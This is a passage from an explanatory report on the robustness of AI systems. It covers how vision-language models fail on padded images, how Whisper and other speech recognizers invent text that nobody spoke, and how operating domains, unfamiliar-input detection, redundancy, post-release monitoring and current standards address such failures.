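Both models have since been replaced. More recently, *Can't Find Waldo* (Schild and de Melo, 2026) tested open models including Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Pixtral on 1,000 questions from five collections. Schild and de Melo either enlarged each picture by a factor of 1.5 to 6 or added white space around the unchanged picture. White space on all sides reduced accuracy by at most 10%, while white space in only one direction reduced it by 5% to 18%, even though it gave the model fewer image pieces to process. They attribute this to the extreme shape of the padded picture, which pushes the model's position encoding outside the range covered in training. If they are right, this is a failure of extrapolation caused by a change that leaves every original pixel intact.

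These changes are much larger than a one-pixel shift, and the two studies do not show how today's leading systems behave. There is some evidence that larger models are more stable; *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) found this consistently within one family of models. The effect of position differed between the studies. That paper found higher accuracy for objects near the edge of the picture, while Schild and de Melo found that models did better with the picture in the centre of the white space than in the top-left corner. A developer therefore has to measure this effect for the model in question.

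### Text that nobody spoke

In a more troubling everyday failure, speech recognizers write sentences that nobody said. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips of interviews through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. In one transcript, Whisper added thanks for watching to the end of a speaker's words about Cinderella and the prince.

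Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for other speakers. Longer stretches without speech made invention more likely, which fits the higher rate for speakers with aphasia, who pause more. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or a false medical detail.

Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 affected clips in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, and only 12 still produced invented text. They also ran a random sample of 250 clips and found one new case. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 95% upper limit for one case in 250 is 1.9%, which is above the original rate.

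Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no invented text on the 187 clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But they had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the other services might have failed on other clips.

Later tests show that other recognizers also write text when there is no speech. On a collection of noise recordings, *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports invented text for 25.2% of files with Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, 29.3% with Funasr-ASR and 4.5% with the paper's own system. The test set also comes from that paper, so the comparison may favour its system. Whisper still performs poorly. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% for Whisper large-v3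 on recordings without speech, and 72.63% for the small version. The larger model did worse here, although larger Whisper models resisted noise and worst-case changes better in Olivier and Raj's tests.

General-purpose models can make the same mistake. *MECAT* (2025) includes two clips without speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported no speech in either, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash described a man talking in one of them. Two clips are too few to estimate an error rate, but this result is a reason to repeat such a test after switching to a newer model.

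### Operating domains and shifted tests

One way to lower the risk is to restrict a system to its operating domain, the conditions for which the developer designed and tested it. Lohn gives the example of a self-driving car that may run only in sunny, dry places. The restriction makes difficult conditions rare, and testers can use the domain to decide what to sample.

Limiting a model to the conditions it was tested in works best when those conditions can be measured. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs, so a program can check whether each one is in range. For images, a description in ordinary words can leave out details that affect the network's output. "Daylight photographs of dogs" covers both the close-up that keeps its label after a one-pixel shift and the photograph of a distant dog whose label changes. Similarly, "recorded English interviews"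 doesn't distinguish speakers who pause for several seconds from those who don't.

Deliberately shifted test data can reveal such gaps. Lohn suggests grading conditions by how far they are from the training data, estimating how often each grade will occur, and setting a required performance for each. A hypothetical example shows how the estimate works:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Error rate | Contribution to errors |
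|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% |
| Slightly outside | 0.9% | 5% | 0.045% |
| Far outside | 0.1% | 40% | 0.040% |

The total error rate is 0.18%, and 1% of the inputs cause almost half of the errors. The estimate depends heavily on the share of each type of input, which is usually a guess. If slightly unfamiliar inputs were three times as common, the total would be 0.27%.

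Testers can include in a test only the shifts they think of, and success on one kind may not extend to another. Azulay and Weiss trained a network on pictures they had shrunk and moved. It became more stable for pictures altered in that way, but they saw no sign that it had learned to ignore shifts in general.

A single average can also hide the users for whom a system works worst. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared six commercial services and found word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for speakers with aphasia than for other speakers. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the rates may have changed. They also recommend counting invented text separately, because word error rate counts ten invented words about a patient's health the same as ten misheard filler words.

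### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could also check whether each input resembles its training data and decline to answer if it does not. Lohn describes detectors that compare the input with the training set, measure how the model spreads its confidence over the possible answers, or examine internal quantities such as gradients. Confidence alone is unreliable because some networks assign almost full confidence to an answer even when the input is far from their training data.

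Inputs just outside the training domain are especially hard to detect because their scores overlap with those of familiar inputs. Suppose a detector gives familiar inputs an average unfamiliarity score of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and flags any input that scores above 1.64, which includes 5% of familiar inputs. With the same standard deviation, it would catch 99% of very unfamiliar inputs if their average score were 4, but only 13% of slightly unfamiliar inputs if their average were 0.5. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the slightly unfamiliar inputs but would also flag more familiar ones.

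Slightly unfamiliar inputs can still cause many errors. Every network's accuracy fell by at least 11 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A worst-case perturbation can change a network's answer while moving the image only about a hundredth of the distance between two unrelated pictures.

Alarms for inputs outside the training domain are hard to use when such inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is outside the domain, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, then 100,000 inputs produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. An operator will probably start to ignore the alarms when about 98% of them are false. The detector also measures only how unfamiliar an input is, so it flags unusual inputs that the model gets right and misses errors on ordinary ones.

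Detection works better for a narrow, known problem. Aparin and colleagues found that the internal activity of Whisper's encoder can be used to distinguish recordings on which Whisper invents text from those on which it does not. Adjusting that activity cut large-v3's rate of invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with slightly more errors on real speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) instead lists the phrases Whisper invents most often so that a program can remove them. This method misses invented phrases that are not on the list and may delete phrases that someone really said.

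Declining to answer is useful only if something safe can happen next. A driver-assistance system can hand control back to an alert driver. Lohn's counterexample is a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger. The car has to swerve or stay on course, however unfamiliar the scene. The developer of such a system has to know how well it performs on unfamiliar inputs, because it cannot refuse them.

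### Repeated answers and second opinions

Running a model on several slightly altered copies of an input can reveal an unstable answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers were much more likely to be correct for pictures where they stayed the same across all the changes. The stability of small open models also helped predict which questions a large commercial model would get right. A system could return the majority answer, or request help when the answers differ.

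The method requires one run per copy and does not correct errors that recur across the copies. A network that relies on grass to recognize lions will probably give the same wrong answer for every small shift of a lion on a city street. Averaging over video frames also adds a delay. Waiting for the next ten frames takes about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 9 metres.

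Koenecke and colleagues found invented text in Whisper's output by transcribing clips twice and looking for those whose transcripts differed between runs and contained extra words. Judging by their figures, Whisper invented text in both runs for 125 of the 187 clips they found, usually with different wording each time. This method would miss a clip if Whisper invented the same text twice, so they describe their count as a likely underestimate.

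A separate sensor or model can catch errors that repetition cannot, if it fails on different inputs. If two components each fail once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses. If a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, they fail together at least once in 1,000. Two networks trained on the same pictures are a poor choice for this. Azulay and Weiss found that three different designs all became unstable on atypical ImageNet pictures, which they attribute to the shared training set. A camera and a radar have less in common, which is why Lohn suggests letting other sensors take over when the camera's images look unreliable.

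Human review has limits. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognize most text that Whisper invents in the middle of speech. That is plausible for an advertisement at the end of a medical interview, but much less so for an extra sentence about a patient's symptoms. Reviewers would be more likely to catch the extra sentence if they listened to the recording, but that removes much of the benefit of automatic transcription. People are also too slow for some tasks, such as the fast cyber defences that Lohn mentions.

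### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cannot cover every condition, so developers also need to observe the system in use. Lohn notes that regulators of many products already combine testing with limited release. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, began with small numbers of vehicles in confined areas. This limits the harm from an unexpected failure, but it also limits the evidence, because a small fleet takes longer to encounter rare conditions. Limited release is poorly suited to nuclear plants, where a single complete failure could be a disaster.

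Monitoring also has to cover changes in the system itself. An update to Whisper in late 2023 changed how often it transcribed words that nobody had said. Rerunning old failures, as Koenecke and colleagues did, shows whether an update fixed them, but detecting new ones requires a fresh random sample. By the 3/n rule, it takes 3,000 transcripts with no invented text to bring the upper limit on the rate of such failures down to 0.1%. Someone also has to compare those transcripts with the recordings, because Whisper gives no error message when it invents fluent text.

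### What the official texts leave open

The older safety standards that Lohn describes at least set numerical limits on failure. The car industry's standard assigns a safety level based on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Only the worst combination requires the highest level, D. As automation removes the driver, control becomes harder, and the same component may need a higher level.

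Rules for AI are less specific. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use and take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not set an error rate, a number of test cases or a perturbation size, so a provider could declare high accuracy on test data from a narrow source and still comply with that part of the Act.

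The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps a developer state a property and try to prove it, but the developer still has to choose which changes matter and how large they may be. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define an operating domain and show that their data represent it. An applicant can check coverage directly for a sensor with a few inputs, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a set of camera images covers "daylight approaches to a runway". The 3/n limit applies only to the approaches that the applicant sampled.
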